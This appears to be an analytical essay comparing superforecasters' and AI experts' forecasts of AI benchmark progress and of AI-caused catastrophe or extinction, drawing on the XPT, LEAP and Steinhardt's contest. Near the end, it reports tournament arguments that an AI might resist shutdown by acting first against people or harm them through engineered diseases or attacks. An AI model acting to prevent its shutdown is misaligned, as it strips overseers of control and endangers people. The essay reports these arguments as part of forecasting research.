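| Range of probabilities they thought "almost impossible" could mean (second survey) | 15 points | 26 points | 33 points |

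Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task, so they were good at more than geopolitics. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

It is less clear that one general ability explains the results. The correlations between the different measures averaged only 0.20, so doing well on one only weakly predicted doing well on another. The regular forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, and the study can't separate the effects of such differences from the effect of talent. Most superforecasters also got the breast cancer problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's.

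The bigger limitation for long-range forecasting is that participants were given all the numbers in the problems, unlike someone answering a question about AI in 2060, who is given none. One survey mentioned a private company selling trips to the Moon by 2040, but participants were asked to interpret a phrase like "likely" in a report about this, not to judge how likely the trips were.

### Which advantages could last for decades

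Careful reasoning about probability should be as useful for forecasts 50 years ahead as for forecasts 50 days ahead. Mellers and colleagues credit superforecasters with "scope sensitivity", meaning they properly adjust a probability when a question covers a longer period or a larger region. Many of the forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study did this badly.

Lower noise should last too, but its benefit is limited. Suppose nobody has any information about which distant events will happen, change still comes 20% of the time, and both groups start from that rate without bias. If each group's noise stayed at the level in the table, the formula of Satopää and colleagues would give expected Brier scores of about 0.23 for untrained individuals and 0.18 for superforecasters. Superforecasters would therefore beat untrained people without being able to tell one distant event from another. Answering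 20% every time would do better still, scoring 0.16, but nobody knows what rate to use for AI.

The tournament offers a little evidence about how these advantages change with the horizon. Satopää and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of the last 60 days before questions resolved. At 60 days, superforecasters' lead over trained ordinary teams came mostly from lower noise and bias, and better information became more important as the outcome approached. This is encouraging because better information is the advantage most likely to disappear at long range, but the analysis covers only two months.

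Frequent updating can't help a forecast that someone makes only once. A superforecaster might revise her estimate for 2100 every year and be very accurate by 2095, but a government that has to act on today's estimate can't benefit from her later revisions. Updating also may not have caused much of superforecasters' short-range accuracy. A contributor to the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* points out that people who update often may do well for other reasons, so paying others to update wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

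Starting from base rates is harder to judge, because it helps on some long-range questions and hurts on others. It works well when change is rare and the rate is stable, as with national borders, but it can fail badly when a trend is steep. If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years, with yearly shocks of about the same size, the chance that it will halve within the next year is practically zero. A forecaster who answered "no" to that question every year would build up a perfect record and could point to a base rate of zero. Yet Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a chance of about 79% that the cost will halve within ten years.

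A thoughtful forecaster would notice the trend and use it, but forecasters in the tournament seldom lost accuracy by expecting too little change, because the status quo held four times out of five. If change came on 60% of a set of long-range questions, someone who answered 21% throughout, the superforecasters' average, would score 0.39, while someone who answered 37%, the untrained average, would score 0.29 (lower is better). Untrained people's tendency to expect more change, which made them less accurate in the tournament, would make them more accurate on these questions.

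Superforecasters may have picked up another habit from competing that would harm long-range forecasts. In the last ten days or so before questions resolved, they gave change a lower probability, on average, than the rate at which it occurred. Satopää and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that some of them were rounding down to win. A forecaster who believes in a 5% risk but announces 0.5% gets a slightly better Brier score each time nothing happens. Over ten such questions, she has a 60% chance of seeing no events and finishing ahead of a rival who reports 5%, even though her expected score is worse. The habit would do little harm in a tournament, but understating the risk of human extinction by a factor of ten would seriously mislead readers.

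### Superforecasters against domain experts

Even if superforecasters keep some of their advantage over the general public, a reader who wants to know about AI can also ask people who build it. Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compared top forecasters with experts of any kind, and thought many of those were poor. In some, the experts had goals other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good combined forecast.

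Their review corrected the field's best-known statistic, that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30%. Mellers and colleagues repeat it in their 2017 paper and cite a study by Seth Goldstein and others. That study compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate algorithm with a prediction market in which analysts traded. The comparison has several problems:

- The algorithm used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as from superforecasters.
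- It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, while the analysts' market had little trading.
- Goldstein and colleagues picked it after seeing how the Project's various methods had scored, although they replied that several others were within 2% of it.

When the Project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' services, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

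The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. A reader of the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. So the study provides little evidence for or against domain experts.

A fair comparison would set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts. Leech and Yagudin found only one such comparison, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, in which the forecasters did about 3% better. In the study they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) more defensibly claims that some non-experts "match or beat" experts. Matching experts without specialist training is remarkable, but premise 4 requires forecasters to beat them.

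The size of the crowds matters because simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. If lower noise accounts for about half of superforecasters' advantage, anyone can get much of the same benefit by averaging the forecasts of many experts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objects that the famous result compared single experts with superforecasters whose forecasts had already been combined, so only the superforecasters had the benefit of averaging.

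Averaging forecasts won't correct an error that all the experts share. AI researchers, for example, might all overrate the importance of their field. Outsiders who don't share the error would then be valuable even if each knew much less. But superforecasters can share an error too, such as expecting the status quo to last.

Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise counts for more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how models improve with size. They guessed, with 40% probability, that the field should look for machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, and, with 33% probability, that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters. If the second guess is right, the choice between superforecasters and experts is partly false, since an expert could learn the useful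 habits faster than a generalist could learn machine learning. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, who complained that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, thinks the best results come from using both groups.

### The case for giving the record some weight

The short-range record deserves some weight despite the doubts about each premise. Ignoring it altogether means assuming that the qualities behind a good forecast change completely somewhere between one year and several decades, and it is hard to see why they would. Overconfidence, inconsistent answers and bad arithmetic make forecasts worse at every horizon, so people who avoid them should have at least a small advantage. The alternative forecasters, AI experts and futurists, haven't shown that they can forecast AI decades ahead either.

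Tetlock and colleagues made this reasoning testable by predicting that accuracy would fall more slowly, as the time horizon lengthens, among people who had shown useful knowledge at short horizons. Accuracy fell faster on borders than on nuclear proliferation, which fits that prediction. The finding concerns professional knowledge of two subjects rather than general forecasting skill, but it is some evidence that short-range success can indicate long-range success.

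The reply is weak because an advantage can disappear without any sharp break. If it halved every 25 years, about 13% of it would remain after 74 years. If it halved every five years, less than one part in ten thousand would remain. Both declines are smooth, and they would be hard to distinguish in a tournament with questions of up to 418 days. Forecasting an unprecedented technology instead of elections could reduce the advantage further, even over a short horizon.

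So superforecasters' short-range record deserves some weight, but nobody can say how much. The choice of weight moderately affects the combined forecast. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 1.1% if the two groups are weighted equally, and about 0.8% if superforecasters get twice the weight of the experts. A reader would have to give one group almost all the weight to end up near either original figure.

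### What AI questions could show

Until recently, there was almost no evidence to test the argument against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic gap in AI forecasting. But superforecasters and AI experts have now answered some of the same questions about the near future of AI, and the four premises lead to different expectations about the results.

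| Premise | If it holds for AI | If it fails for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is reliable | People who did well on earlier AI questions stay ahead on new ones | The rankings change from one set of questions to the next |
| The skill is general | Superforecasters lead on AI by about as much as on elections and prices | Their lead shrinks or vanishes |
| The skill survives steep change | Superforecasters guess too high about as often as too low | They keep expecting too little change, and miss by more at longer horizons |
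| The skill outweighs expertise | Superforecasters' average beats the average of as many AI experts | The experts tie or win |

Failure on short-range AI questions would be stronger evidence about superforecasters' long-range skill than success would. If they misjudge AI two years ahead, we have little reason to expect better from them at 74 years, but success at two years would leave most of that distance untested. The direction of their errors will be especially informative, because random errors would mostly cancel in an average, while a habit of expecting too little change would still bias the average, and the bias would grow with the horizon. A single unexpected breakthrough could also make everyone's forecasts too low on dozens of questions at once, so we could establish that superforecasters have such a habit only if they missed in the same direction over several years and on different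 kinds of questions.

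## AI forecasts that have come due

Most AI forecasting questions that have resolved so far concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that developers use to measure their systems. Benchmarks suit forecasting because the outcome is a published number. Scores can also rise so fast that even short-range forecasts are badly wrong, so these questions provide early evidence of how forecasters handle rapid change.

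### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. He asked them how high the best AI system would score on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most notable were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The others tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and objects in images altered to fool them. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later dates.

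Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, graded the first round himself.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell far in the upper tail. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt, but it passed 50% in the first year.

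The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google released the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too high. Scores on a new benchmark can jump when somebody first makes a serious attempt at it, so the measured accuracy of a forecast for a single date depends on whether that date falls before or after the jump. The forecasters' mistake was to give such a jump almost no probability.

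The forecasters could have found a base rate for such jumps. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. He thought few people had yet tried MATH, and that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight. Sarma and colleagues report that systems often come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years.

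Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and its interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

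He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence was informal. For example, one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

A year later, Steinhardt changed his mind about experts. He had published his own forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* compares them with other people's. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, but Steinhardt estimates that combining two methods already published at the time would have scored 74.2%. Someone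 who followed the research could have noticed this without being a skilled forecaster.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and AI experts about the same two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, but only for 2024 and 2030. Steinhardt therefore used Metaculus's 2023 forecasts in place of actual results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If Metaculus had agreed with the XPT groups, all four would have been about 5%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters.

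That ranking is based on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt, who made it, was one of the forecasters ranked. But he had published his reasoning in advance, so readers could check the reasoning as well as the final numbers. He correctly named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

The experts' advantage may have come partly from knowing about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed Google's 50.3% result. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. So they did get feedback within months, and it moved their forecasts in the right direction.

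### The first results from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. It rewarded the 169 participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

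The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes. These include results on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

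| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures only make sense as probabilities of scoring at least as high as the actual result, because any exact score is very unlikely in advance. They show how far each result exceeded a group's expectations but don't measure accuracy, since someone who had predicted perfect scores on everything would have given all these outcomes close to 100%. For a well-calibrated group, these figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%.

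The four outcomes were far from independent, because larger language models and better training methods raised scores on many tests at once. If they had been independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. That would be strong evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated and weaker evidence that the experts were. If the four had always moved together, the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4, and a calibrated group could easily have been that unlucky. The true chances are somewhere between these two sets of figures.

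Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The table compares their median forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32, so their low AI forecasts did not come from a general reluctance to expect change. The experts overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60 and also made larger errors than the superforecasters on hydrogen.

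In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. That made the experts look better on AI, where progress was fast, and worse on climate, where it was slow. Someone with no knowledge of either subject but slightly more optimism about technology in general would have produced the same pattern. The experts' lead on AI is therefore weaker evidence of insight than it appears from the first table, at least until they show that they can predict which technologies will advance quickly and which slowly.

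Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group in the XPT was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, about the difference between the 57th percentile and the 50th. The Forecasting Research Institute did not find this difference statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters' advantage over ordinary people thus seems to extend well beyond elections and border clashes, though their months of argument with well-informed opponents probably contributed to it. The groups' similar accuracy does not support the premise that general skill outweighs expertise.

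Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On the four AI outcomes, predicting no change would have been badly wrong. An average over 38 questions, most of them questions where little changed, can hide a failure on the few where something dramatic happens, and long-range questions about AI are interesting because something dramatic might happen.

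The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Someone who wants to use superforecasters' predictions about AI should at least take the median of several and compare it with the trend.

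### The panel's forecasts since 2025

The Institute began surveying a larger group, known as LEAP, in June 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in industry and policy. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have come due.

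One forecast that has already proved wrong was for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that the 2026 question cannot now resolve below 33%.

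A reader of that article objected that the test contained only 15 problems. When the question was asked, the leading models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15, and the chance that at least one model does so rises with each model tested. The experts' forecasts were very probably too low, but each problem changes the score by seven percentage points, so the test can't show precisely by how much.

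Another question used the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a system completes with a given success rate. In April and May 2026, LEAP's members predicted the longest time horizon that any system would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), most of the growth that the experts and superforecasters expected in eight months had come in less than three weeks.

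The forecasts seem to extend an earlier rate of growth, though growth had already sped up. METR estimated that horizons measured at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly what the experts forecast. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon had recently been doubling every 4.2 months, which would give about six hours. The question stays open until the end of the year, and newer systems may be hard to measure because METR says its current tasks are unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

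Superforecasters were less cautious than experts about this benchmark. They predicted that a system would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, a date two years earlier than experts did. In LEAP's earlier surveys the two groups usually agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to predict more progress. Superforecasters may also be too cautious about AI's ability to forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI had probably matched them. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them.

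LEAP's experts also have a pending forecast about mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Some of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that AI systems solved under 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. That argument no longer held by September 2026, when QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier. In the same month OpenAI made a claim about Navier–Stokes, one of the six problems still open. The claim doesn't count for or against the experts until it is shown to hold up and meet LEAP's criteria. If it does, an event to which they gave a 10% chance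 will have happened more than a year before the deadline.

### A capability that had already arrived

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, found a different kind of error. Forecasters thought AI systems had yet to reach a level of skill in virology that existing systems already had. A test of those systems, rather than foresight, would have been enough to avoid the error.

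The mistake matters for longer forecasts because they start from an estimate of the present. If forecasters think a capability is several years away when it already exists, they will expect its consequences at least that many years too late, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound. If risk depends on that capability, their estimate of today's risk will also be out of date. Biologists could make this mistake as easily as superforecasters, since knowing virology doesn't tell anyone what the latest language model can do. The relevant expertise would have been familiarity with current AI systems.

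This kind of error is easier to correct than most. An organiser can give forecasters up-to-date test results before they answer, or first ask them what systems can do today and then show them how far off they were.

### People who expected rapid progress

So far the misses on AI have mostly been in one direction, perhaps because most forecasters doubted that AI would advance quickly. In a survey by the publication AI Digest, 421 people without such doubts forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less.

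Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results. The last column gives the forecast change as a percentage of the actual change, so a figure below 100% means respondents expected too little change.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
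| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

Their benchmark forecasts were good. By the same measure, Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 13% of the first year's rise on MATH. Part of the improvement came from better information, since some respondents already knew that OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Respondents may also have done better because fast progress on benchmarks had become the trend by 2025, so extending it gave good forecasts.

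On Cybench, some respondents ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The OSWorld forecast missed by more than Epoch AI first reported. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the respondents' forecasts were too high, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be the reason. Epoch AI doubted this, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems (out of 500) that its models often failed, and at least 59% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%. The median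 forecast of 88% would have been close to impossible to reach without cheating, and even forecasters who understood AI perfectly would have guessed too high unless they had inspected the tests.

The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. The survey had given them an old starting figure, and the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many would have guessed too low even with the correct figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but the companies' revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The respondents overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

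They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed: 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. Their average Brier score on these questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. Many respondents had not expected models to give real help to people without expertise who wanted to build such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

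The forecasts were good for benchmarks but not for AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI suggests that this is because forecasters had less data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. For estimates of extinction risk, errors about real-world effects are more worrying than errors about benchmarks. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

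Scenario writers go further than survey respondents by describing whole sequences of events. In August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that described the future of AI year by year. It put language models and chatbots at the centre of events more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, which looks prescient. The narrative can't be scored the way Hypermind's numerical forecasts could be within a year, so grading it takes the same kind of judgement that Arb needed for Clarke's predictions.

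Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. When they later graded the scenario's predictions for the months since, they found that progress had been slower than predicted. The superforecasters had instead underestimated progress, as had Lifland in 2021, when his forecast for MATH was far too low.

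The dates in a scenario tend to be too early, and this can happen even if its authors are well calibrated about each step. Each step depends on the one before it, so any delay pushes back all later steps. When a step comes early, though, the next one often still has to wait for something else. Comparing a scenario's dates with a superforecaster's median is therefore slightly unfair, unless the scenario's authors say which dates they consider equally likely to be too early or too late.

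### Who graded, and which questions resolve first

Nearly everyone who graded these forecasts had a stake in them. Steinhardt judged a contest he had designed and then entered. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its own tournament and its own panel, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own scenario. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and with the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. OpenAI determined the answers to the questions about its risk ratings by setting the ratings.

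There is no sign that any of the graders cheated, and some of the grades went against them. Grading a forecast against a published benchmark score also takes much less judgement than grading Clarke's remarks about robots. But small rules can change a result. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool for running code, and the score didn't count in the contest because the rules banned calculators. Graders also choose which results to lead an article with, and a spectacular miss attracts more readers than a roughly correct forecast.

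The timing of results creates a stronger bias, for the same reason that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve "yes" first. LEAP's coding forecast for 2026 failed as soon as a higher score appeared, but if AI falls short of the panel's other forecasts, that won't be clear until those questions close. The XPT's Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it too could resolve early only if progress was fast. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT's benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

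Even those cover a small part of the subject over a short time. Open Philanthropy commissioned a much broader set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Four years later, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 of the 111 questions as clearly resolved.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

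## Forecasts of distant AI outcomes

The XPT's organisers ran the tournament mainly to collect forecasts of catastrophe and extinction up to 2100, so most of what they wanted to know will still be unresolved in 2030. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament produced the first public forecasts of extinction through AI that superforecasters had made with rewards on offer.

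### How the tournament worked

Tournament organizers normally pay forecasters once the outcomes are known. Few people would work for a prize due in 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

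The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them answered as AI specialists. Two analysts read the applicants' publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled their disagreements.

The tournament had four stages. People first answered alone, then debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which wrote up their main arguments. In the last stage, each mixed team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts.

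The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that resolved by 2030. For questions with later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which also required each person to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Scott Alexander, who discussed the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under this definition. He estimates that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but both took decades.

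Both definitions count only deaths. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left most people alive, neither question would resolve "yes". The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so it is not directly comparable with the tournament's figures.

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives each group's median probability that AI will have caused the event by the end of the year shown.

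| Event | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

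Experts' probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, killing a tenth of humanity, was 5.6 times as high as superforecasters'. Their probability that AI would cause extinction was 7.9 times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and much less of it is about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone.

Superforecasters also expected the danger to come later. They placed over nine-tenths of the extinction risk after 2050, while experts placed a little under two-thirds after that date. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

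It is hard to know how literally to take such small numbers. When the Institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. The two versions also gave different examples of small probabilities, which may have caused part of the drop. An employee of the Institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, guessed that the wording mattered less to tournament participants, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still have cut participants' estimates a thousandfold. The tournament did not test the effect of wording on either group.

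Some of the medians also come from small groups. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is one of two public reviews of the tournament's working paper. The Unjournal later said that the reviewers had wanted more statistical metrics and inference. It also said, based on a language model's comparison of the two versions, that the version published in a journal had not added them. The working paper did give confidence intervals for the medians, which show how much a median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each person was.

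### What they disagreed about

The teams' written arguments dealt mostly with whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by the date in question and whether it could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

People with low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would gain little from the great effort of killing them, and that people would defend themselves. People with high estimates listed possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They also thought that AI might have reasons to harm people without any ill will, for example by acting first to prevent people from shutting it down or by using up resources that people need to live.

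A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two issues. It asked for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by then. It defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to change the world as profoundly. Superforecasters' median forecasts were 13% for AGI and 1% for extinction given AGI, while experts' were 20% and 6%.

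Multiplying the two answers gives the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070. We can also combine one group's answer about the date with the other group's answer about the danger.

| | With superforecasters' view of the danger (1%) | With experts' view of the danger (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| With superforecasters' chance of AGI (13%) | 0.13% | 0.78% |
| With experts' chance of AGI (20%) | 0.20% | 1.20% |

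Swapping the superforecasters' and experts' dates changes the risk by a factor of about 1.5, and swapping their views of the danger changes it by a factor of six. These estimates are rough because they multiply medians from different questions in a survey that offered no reward for accuracy. But they suggest that superforecasters would have remained much less worried than the experts even if they had accepted the experts' dates.

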